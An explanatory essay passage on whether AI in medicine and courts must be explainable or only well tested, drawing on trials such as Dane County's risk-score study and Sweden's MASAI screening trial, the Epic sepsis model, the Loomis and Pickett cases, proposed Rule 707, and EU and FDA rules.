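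Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, describe the trial and its results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court made the score available in a random half of first hearings. The officials who ran the hearings, called commissioners, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go free without paying. The score moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For people with a rating of 5 for new crime, the decisions were:

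| Decision | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no measurable effect on what happened afterwards. In the group with the score, 28% were arrested for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without it. The trial also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

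Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the score did not separate risky from safe defendants well, since people with high and low ratings missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail itself may have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have changed the outcome for very few people.

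Judges might still have made better decisions, for instance by imposing unnecessary cash bail less often. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, handle this by comparing the two random groups. Suppose that N of every 100 people would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If judges without the score give a signature bond to 50 of those N people, the other N − 50 get unnecessary cash bail. If judges with the score give it to 53, the number is N − 53. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, so whatever N is, the score prevents about three unnecessary cash bail decisions per 100 people.

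With this method, they found that the score did not significantly improve decisions. The judge went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Unlike the radiologists, the judge was right to overrule the advice fairly often.

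The evidence for these conclusions is limited. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the trial's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), covers only one judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data. The trial compared a transparent score with no score, so it can't show whether judges would have used a secret or more complex score better or worse. The county did not wait for the results. It planned to provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019) in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

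In a much larger sister trial, judges in four Utah counties decided 9,855 cases from written files without a hearing. The decisions reported in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges released 18% of people without cash bail when they did not have the score and 24% when they did. Even with the score, they went against its recommendation in about 52% of cases, nearly always by being harsher. The paper's tables imply overall rearrest rates of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

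Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would change someone's likelihood of being rearrested. A risk score, however clear, only estimates that likelihood if the person is released. Two people can have the same high score even if bail would prevent one from committing a crime and make no difference to the other. Bail could even raise a third person's risk. They propose scores that compare the likely results of each decision, with the court deciding how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake.

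Judges may also lose interest in a score over time. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares people arrested just before and just after a large Texas county introduced risk assessments overnight. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

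## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

Explanations often failed to help doctors catch a model's errors, and a fully transparent score changed little in court. Some researchers conclude that hospitals should put less effort into explaining models and more into testing whether patients do better when doctors use them. Breast screening provides good evidence for this approach. But few developers have tested their medical products that way, and many court decisions have no outcome to test against.

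### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In his 2019 essay, Alex John London starts from an idea that dates back to Aristotle, that experts should be able to explain why their recommendations are right. Structural engineers can do this because they know what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, but doctors often can't because the causes of many diseases are poorly understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it helps.

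London adds that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

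London concludes that hospitals should judge a model much as they judge a drug. Its developers would state exactly which task it is for, as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. They would test it on data from varied settings, run a prospective trial against usual care, and keep checking its accuracy after hospitals adopt it. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice", because patients are harmed if a simpler model misses more disease.

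London also reads the asthma case differently. He argues that a model that gives pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death is right about what happens under standard care. It could help doctors find patients who are likely to die despite that care, but using it to decide who needs intensive care would be dangerous. He sees the mistake as using a model for a task for which nobody has validated it. He thinks readable models may encourage this mistake, because people treat the associations they see as causes.

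This is a fair account of the error, but the researchers found the error by reading a rule, and a test on past records would have missed it. A prospective trial might have exposed it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion, arguing that current explanation methods offer doctors false hope for decisions about a single patient. Like Rudin, they object that a heat map doesn't show which feature in the marked area influenced the network's output. Doctors usually assume it was the feature they noticed themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, on the developer's own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to make models safe and fair. They still consider explanations useful for developers or auditors looking for faults across many cases.

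In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) agree that explanations can't replace trials, but they argue that hospitals don't have to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. An explanation can show that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial or exposes patients to the model. Cinà and colleagues also think the objection about single patients applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, but if she learns that a prediction depends on a patient's glucose level, she can judge whether that makes sense. She would still need some assurance that the explanation is faithful to the model.

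They find the comparison with drugs misleading because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, since the operator has to know how the machine can fail. The comparison is also weak because an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratory routines and record-keeping. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it gets in the way of models working in new settings and of clinicians making good decisions with them. A trial in one place provides only limited evidence about either elsewhere.

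### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for relying on tests comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

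| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be aggressive, and they are the main measure of what screening misses.

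*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers. The trial aimed to show that the AI group's rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

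The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers radiologists found with AI, 1.4 more per 1,000 women, because interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Apart from chance, the other 1.2 have two possible explanations. Some may be cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, and finding them earlier could save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

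The trial can't separate these possibilities because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

Nobody in the trial had to know how the network calculated its scores, which supports London's view. But at least one radiologist looked at each mammogram and could check every area the system had marked. A system for diabetic eye disease comes closer to replacing understanding with testing, because no specialist reviews its results. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, but the trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

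Trial results can also go out of date. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement, but it changes which women get a second radiologist, so a hospital that installs it can't assume it will match MASAI's results exactly.

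Moving from past records to live use can cause problems too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers tested it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to recalibrate the score at which the system recommends further tests.

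### How many products have had a trial

MASAI is an exception. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Devices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
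| With results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the figure of 34 may be too high, because the review's own breakdown lists four of these trials as retrospective. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer, and only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients.

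In 28 of the trials, the main result was a measure of accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. This is a serious limitation, because an accurate model doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult written cases, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

The review probably misses some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, some of which they could not open, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. This approach can overlook trials that independent researchers run on a product already on sale. Some products, such as software that speeds up scan reconstruction, also have little need for a trial with deaths as the outcome. But even if ten times as many devices had been evaluated on patient outcomes,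 they would make up only about 2% of the total.

London defends the use of opaque models that have passed rigorous tests. A hospital that buys an opaque model that has not passed such tests may have neither an understanding of how it works nor good evidence that it helps patients.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The software company Epic released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital, they found an AUC of 0.63.

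*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. The model raised alerts for 6,971 admissions, 18% of the total, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, were cases of sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

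The model was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network, and its inputs included antibiotics (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic kept the formula private. If the company had published it, any doctor could have objected that when a patient is on antibiotics, somebody usually already suspects an infection. Disclosure might have exposed part of the problem years before the Michigan test.

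In 2022 Epic introduced a second version, which uses boosted trees and is harder to follow. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

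The last row assumes that each hospital sets its alerts to catch 60% of cases. The more complex version did better at every site, but this doesn't show that complexity was the reason. Epic had also corrected faults in the first version's design, and each site had adjusted the new version to local data.

The second version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of cases, the Michigan hospital would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

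### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

A model can pass an accuracy test and still do harm if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found such a case when they audited a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Sánchez cites industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

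The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. But the American health system spends less on black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, and a year of care costs $9,000 for the white patient and $7,000 for the black patient (invented figures). A model that predicts both costs exactly has no error, but if the programme takes everyone above $8,000, it will accept only the white patient.

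Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores of 49,618 patients with how ill they were. In a simulation that corrected it, black patients' share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed this fault, and neither would a perfectly faithful account of how the model predicts them. The audit is therefore a good example of testing outcomes instead of explaining a model. But it worked because the researchers suspected that cost was the wrong outcome and had records of a better one. The most useful transparency would have been to tell hospitals, in one sentence, that the score predicts costs.

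Trials can also miss harms that appear later. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A later study at four Polish centres found that doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI became routine to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have become less vigilant, but the study was not randomised, and other changes over those months could explain the fall.

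Outside researchers found the faults in both the sepsis model and the cost algorithm after the products were in wide use. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, cites both cases as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which the duties to validate, monitor and correct a system are not clearly assigned or carried out. Testing can take the place of understanding only if someone is responsible for it and has the power to withdraw a product that fails.

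### Why courts are harder to test

A hospital can usually find out whether its patients recovered, but a court that detains someone before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. This is called the selective labels problem. The outcome is recorded only for people whom judges released, and judges don't choose them at random.

Suppose that 100 young defendants have identical records. The judge releases 40 of them because of something reassuring that the records leave out, such as an employer who came to the hearing. These invented figures include one that no court could know:

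| Judge's decision | Defendants | Rearrested if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 40 | 10 |
| Detain | 60 | 36 (unobservable) |

The court released 40 of the 100 defendants, and 10 of them (25%) were rearrested. A model trained on the court's data would assign a 25% risk to all 100 defendants, and a test on other released defendants would confirm that figure. But if the court relied on the model and released everyone, 46 people would be rearrested instead of the expected 25, because 36 of the 60 detained defendants would be rearrested. The court could not learn this from its data, which include rearrests only for released defendants. From those data, it could conclude only that the total would be between 10 and 70.

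Researchers can partly get around this problem. When cases go to judges at random, they can compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some of the people a strict judge would detain. This comparison still provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail. A randomised trial like the one in Dane County compares everyone in the two groups, whatever the judge decided, so it can show whether adding a score changes the results. The problem mostly disappears for prisoners who have served their full sentences, because all of them are released.

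Even complete rearrest data would not measure crime, because many offences never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested have done nothing wrong. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. If the police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 20% and 10%. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still wrongly rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous.

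The cost algorithm had the same kind of fault, but this one is harder to uncover. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records. An auditor has nothing equally good to compare arrests with, because no court has a record of every crime.

It isn't clear what a test of a sentencing model would measure. A sentence is supposed to reflect how serious the offence was, how much the offender is to blame, and any danger the offender still poses. No later event shows that three years was the right punishment for a robbery and four years was too long. Developers can test whether a model matches past sentences, but this measures agreement with the judges who gave them, including any prejudices they had. Doctors also disagree about treatment, but they can often settle this by finding out which patients live longer.

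Tests also produce averages, which are less useful to a defendant than to a patient. MASAI gives a woman a good reason to accept AI-supported screening, even though it can't show whether she will be one of those who benefit. Detention is meant to protect other people, and the defendant is the one harmed if it is a mistake. If a score like COMPAS correctly classifies 65% of defendants, that figure doesn't help him show that the score is wrong about him. To do that, he needs to know which facts counted against him.

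Some critics of explainable AI accept this distinction. The journalist Pearson reports that Babic and colleagues consider the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare overstated and think that requiring it seldom helps. But they allow that in some settings people may reasonably give up some accuracy for procedural fairness. A bail hearing is probably one such setting. Tests are still necessary there, because a court shouldn't use a score that can't predict rearrest, but a good test result doesn't answer the defendant's objection.

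### Is human judgement any easier to inspect?

Defenders of opaque models reply that people are opaque too. London describes a clinician's judgement as the product of a neural network in her head that others often can't inspect. When she decides how a patient's age and other illnesses should affect the treatment, it may be unclear what information she used or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. Demanding an explanation from software but not from her looks like a double standard. London adds that the software's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than hers.

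The usual answer is that courts have ways of dealing with opaque people. A lawyer can ask an expert witness which facts she relied on, whether she considered another explanation and what would change her mind. If her answers contradict one another, the court can give her opinion less weight. When a judge gives written reasons, an appeal court can find a legal error in them and overturn the decision without knowing what the judge was thinking. A bare risk score contains no reasoning for an appeal court to review. The defence may be able to correct an input, but it can't get the defendant's new job counted in the score if the form has no place for it.

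Rerunning a model with one fact changed is also a kind of cross-examination, without the risk that a witness will slant answers to protect their reputation. But a court can order a witness to answer, while the owner of a secret model can refuse access to it.

The human safeguards are also weaker in practice than in principle. Judges in the Utah trial decided thousands of cases from written files without a hearing, so the defence could not question anyone before the decision. An appeal may come too late to help someone jailed for two weeks. Cross-examination also tests the reasons people give, which may not be their real ones. The double-standard objection is strongest when there is no hearing, because a published, well-tested score could be easier to challenge than a judge's unexplained decision.

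It is weaker when many courts rely on the same model. One judge's mistaken idea about young defendants affects the cases in one courtroom, and another judge may not share it, but a model with the same mistake affects every court that uses it, as Epic's first sepsis model affected hundreds of hospitals. A single correction can also reach all of those courts if someone finds the mistake and the model's owner agrees to fix it.

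## What courts and regulators require

A law can require disclosure of material such as the inputs, source code or test results. It can also require a summary of reasons that the person affected can follow, or a model that people can read in full. American courts have mostly dealt with disclosure and European law with summaries of reasons, while a general duty to use readable models remains a proposal.

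### A secret score at sentencing

The leading American decision on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales.

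The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor relied on them anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, as a reason to refuse probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check a score whose formula was secret. The court replied that he could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry that he had 12 earlier arrests. He could correct a typing error that way, but he could not tell whether the correction would change his score, or argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

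He also objected that COMPAS scores people by the group they resemble. The court agreed that this would raise a problem if the score decided the sentence, but held that judges may consider it with other evidence. The court expected judges to disregard a score that does not fit the defendant, and noted that the state's corrections department predicted its own staff would disagree with COMPAS scores in about 10% of cases.

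Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. The court accepted either use, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate. The court did not rule on equal protection because Loomis had not claimed a violation.

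The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

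- the developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
- COMPAS was developed for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing

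The court expected these warnings to change as new studies appeared. A judge can learn from the warnings to treat the score with caution, but not how far to adjust it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should be a 6.

The demand for independent reasons is also easy to meet. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But his statement was itself an after-the-fact explanation that nobody could test.

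All seven justices agreed on the result, and two wrote separate opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect due process. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* lists secrecy and the use of gender among the questions he raised. The Supreme Court declined in June 2017, which set no precedent, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts. Idaho, by contrast, passed a law in 2019 that opens the data and records behind pretrial risk scores to the public and bars developers from using trade secrecy to withhold them from a defendant.

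### DNA software and facial recognition

Defendants have had more success in getting information about software that helps to prove guilt. A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Programs such as TrueAllele compare two explanations of the mixture:

likelihood ratio = probability of this mixture if the defendant contributed / probability if an unrelated person did

A ratio of one million means the mixture is a million times more probable if the defendant contributed than if they did not. The program is a statistical model, not a deep network, but its result depends on many modelling choices and a large amount of code.

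In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence wanted to examine TrueAllele's source code. The developer argued that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable, and that its roughly 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The appeal court still granted the defence access to the code and to records such as test results and bug reports, under an order that protected the company's secrets. The defence could then use this material to challenge the software before the trial judge decided whether to admit its results.

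Defence experts have good reason to want the code as well as the studies. When a court gave one expert access to the code of a DNA program developed in New York City, he found that it discarded some data in a way its developers had not disclosed. But *Pickett* is a precedent only in New Jersey, and a California appeal court protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret in 2015.

Source code is less informative about a deep network, because it mainly describes how to multiply and add the weights. Such networks enter criminal cases mainly through facial recognition. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the lists closest to the suspect's. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New York police ran such a search for investigators of a New Jersey robbery, and it returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs.

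The appeal court held that the defence was entitled to information about the search, including the program's design, its error rates, the database, any changes to the photograph and the other candidates returned. This information can matter a great deal, even though it doesn't make the network readable. If a program wrongly matched one in a million pairs of faces, for example, a search of ten million photographs would produce about ten false matches. If the robber's photo is not in the database, every match is an innocent person who looks like him, and a witness may well make the same mistake as the program.

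A defence expert could also rerun the search with an unedited photograph, or check whether another candidate lived near the crime. For these purposes, a record of the search is more useful than an explanation of what each layer of the network computes.

### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Federal courts have no separate rule for AI evidence. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, including when the expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a possible gap, because Rule 702 would not clearly apply if a non-expert police employee who merely ran a facial recognition program presented its result.

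The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Public comment opened in August 2025, and the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided not to advance it.

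Under the revised text, the party offering the output would have to show that:

1. it will help the judge or jury
2. it is based on sufficient facts or data
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods
4. it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

A party offering evidence produced by an AI system would ordinarily need an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

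Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain a system, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Sufficiently good tests could thus take the place of understanding how the system works, much as London proposes for medicine.

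Those tests would have to match the circumstances of the case. Under the note, courts should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system. If a facial recognition program was tested on passport photographs, a court would therefore need further evidence before relying on its match from a blurred security video.

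However, the note describes the problem poorly. It attributes unexplainable results to machines that have learned to program themselves, but an ordinary network whose designers chose every step of its training can be just as hard to explain. A court that took the wording literally might overlook such a network. The definition of AI is also broad enough to cover software that calculates a point score, which an expert could explain much more easily.

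Opponents mostly doubt that courts need the proposed rule. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department thinks Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addresses speculative future needs. The American Bar Association calls the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). By contrast, Furman's report notes that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association believe parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters wanted to require an expert whenever a party offers AI output, because nobody can cross-examine a program.

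The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By that estimate, it could not apply before 2029 even if officials revive it.

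The federal rules of evidence would not cover most risk scores, because they generally do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings. Wisconsin's rules have the same exception, so the Wisconsin court refused to consider whether COMPAS met the standard for scientific evidence. A defendant may therefore have a stronger right to examine the software that identified him than the software that helps decide whether he goes to prison.

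### The argument for a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal defendants should have a right not only to disclosure but to "glass box" AI, which people can fully understand. They base this on the constitutional rights to due process and to challenge the prosecution's evidence. Judges have often let the state limit these rights because they assume that black boxes are more accurate. If understandable models are as accurate, secrecy and complexity don't benefit the public, and the state has no good reason to impose them.

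Garrett and Rudin add that criminal records contain many errors, which lawyers and judges are more likely to notice if they can understand the model. They would therefore require any AI used in a criminal case to be a glass box unless the government can justify an exception. They do not argue that courts have to use AI.

The argument is strongest for risk scores, where short formulas have matched the accuracy of commercial tools in several places. It is weaker for facial recognition because nobody has a point score that recognises faces, so there is much less support for the premise that a readable model would be equally accurate. The government could try to justify an exception on that ground, and the dispute would again be about error rates and search records.

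Another objection is that existing rights do not extend that far. American courts have generally held that a machine's raw output is not a witness's statement, so the right to confront witnesses does not apply to it. Due process requires a fair chance to challenge evidence, but a court could decide that access to test results, the code and an independent expert is enough. Garrett and Rudin can answer that this is expensive, and that few defendants can pay someone to study 170,000 lines of code. A model that fits on one sheet of paper would let an ordinary public defender do some of that work.

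A ban on black boxes could also hurt defendants. The same DNA software that links one person to a crime can exclude another, and an innocent prisoner may have no other evidence. Making the rule a right of the accused could avoid this problem, because the defence could waive it. But a waiver would not help if the rule also stopped laboratories from buying the software.

### Explanations under European law

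The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

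In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of which of their personal data the system had used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

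The court suggested that a company could comply by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, so a company could meet the requirement even with a deep network. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so a merely plausible account isn't enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

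Before this ruling, Rudin objected that a right to an explanation does not guarantee an accurate or complete one. The ruling partly addresses this objection, but one counterfactual still describes very little of a model's behaviour. A customer who learns that a higher income would have changed the result still does not know whether the model unfairly penalises them for their postcode.

The GDPR also has a limited role in medicine and criminal justice. A doctor who considers a prediction and then makes her own decision is not making a solely automated one. If she almost always follows the prediction, the law is less clear, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Police, prosecutors and criminal courts come under a separate directive, which restricts automated decisions but does not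 include the right to information about the logic behind them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 13, developers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, guard against automation bias and override the output. Neither article bans deep networks, and a developer can comply without making the weights understandable.

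Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers many of the police and court systems on the Act's high-risk list. It generally does not cover software that is high-risk because it is a medical device, which falls under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose scan a neural network misread would usually have to rely on other law.

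The Act as passed set starting dates of August 2, 2026 for the systems on that list and August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### Medical software and the FDA

In the United States, the question of whether a doctor can understand software affects whether the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted some software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the four conditions, all of which a product must meet:

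1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

The current version of the guidance dates from January 29, 2026. It replaced a January 6 version, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes as a revision of the 2022 guidance. It is not binding, and a developer can meet the legal conditions in another way.

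To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag problems such as missing values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is secret. The summary of the method may include its logic, but the FDA does not ask for the formula or the weights.

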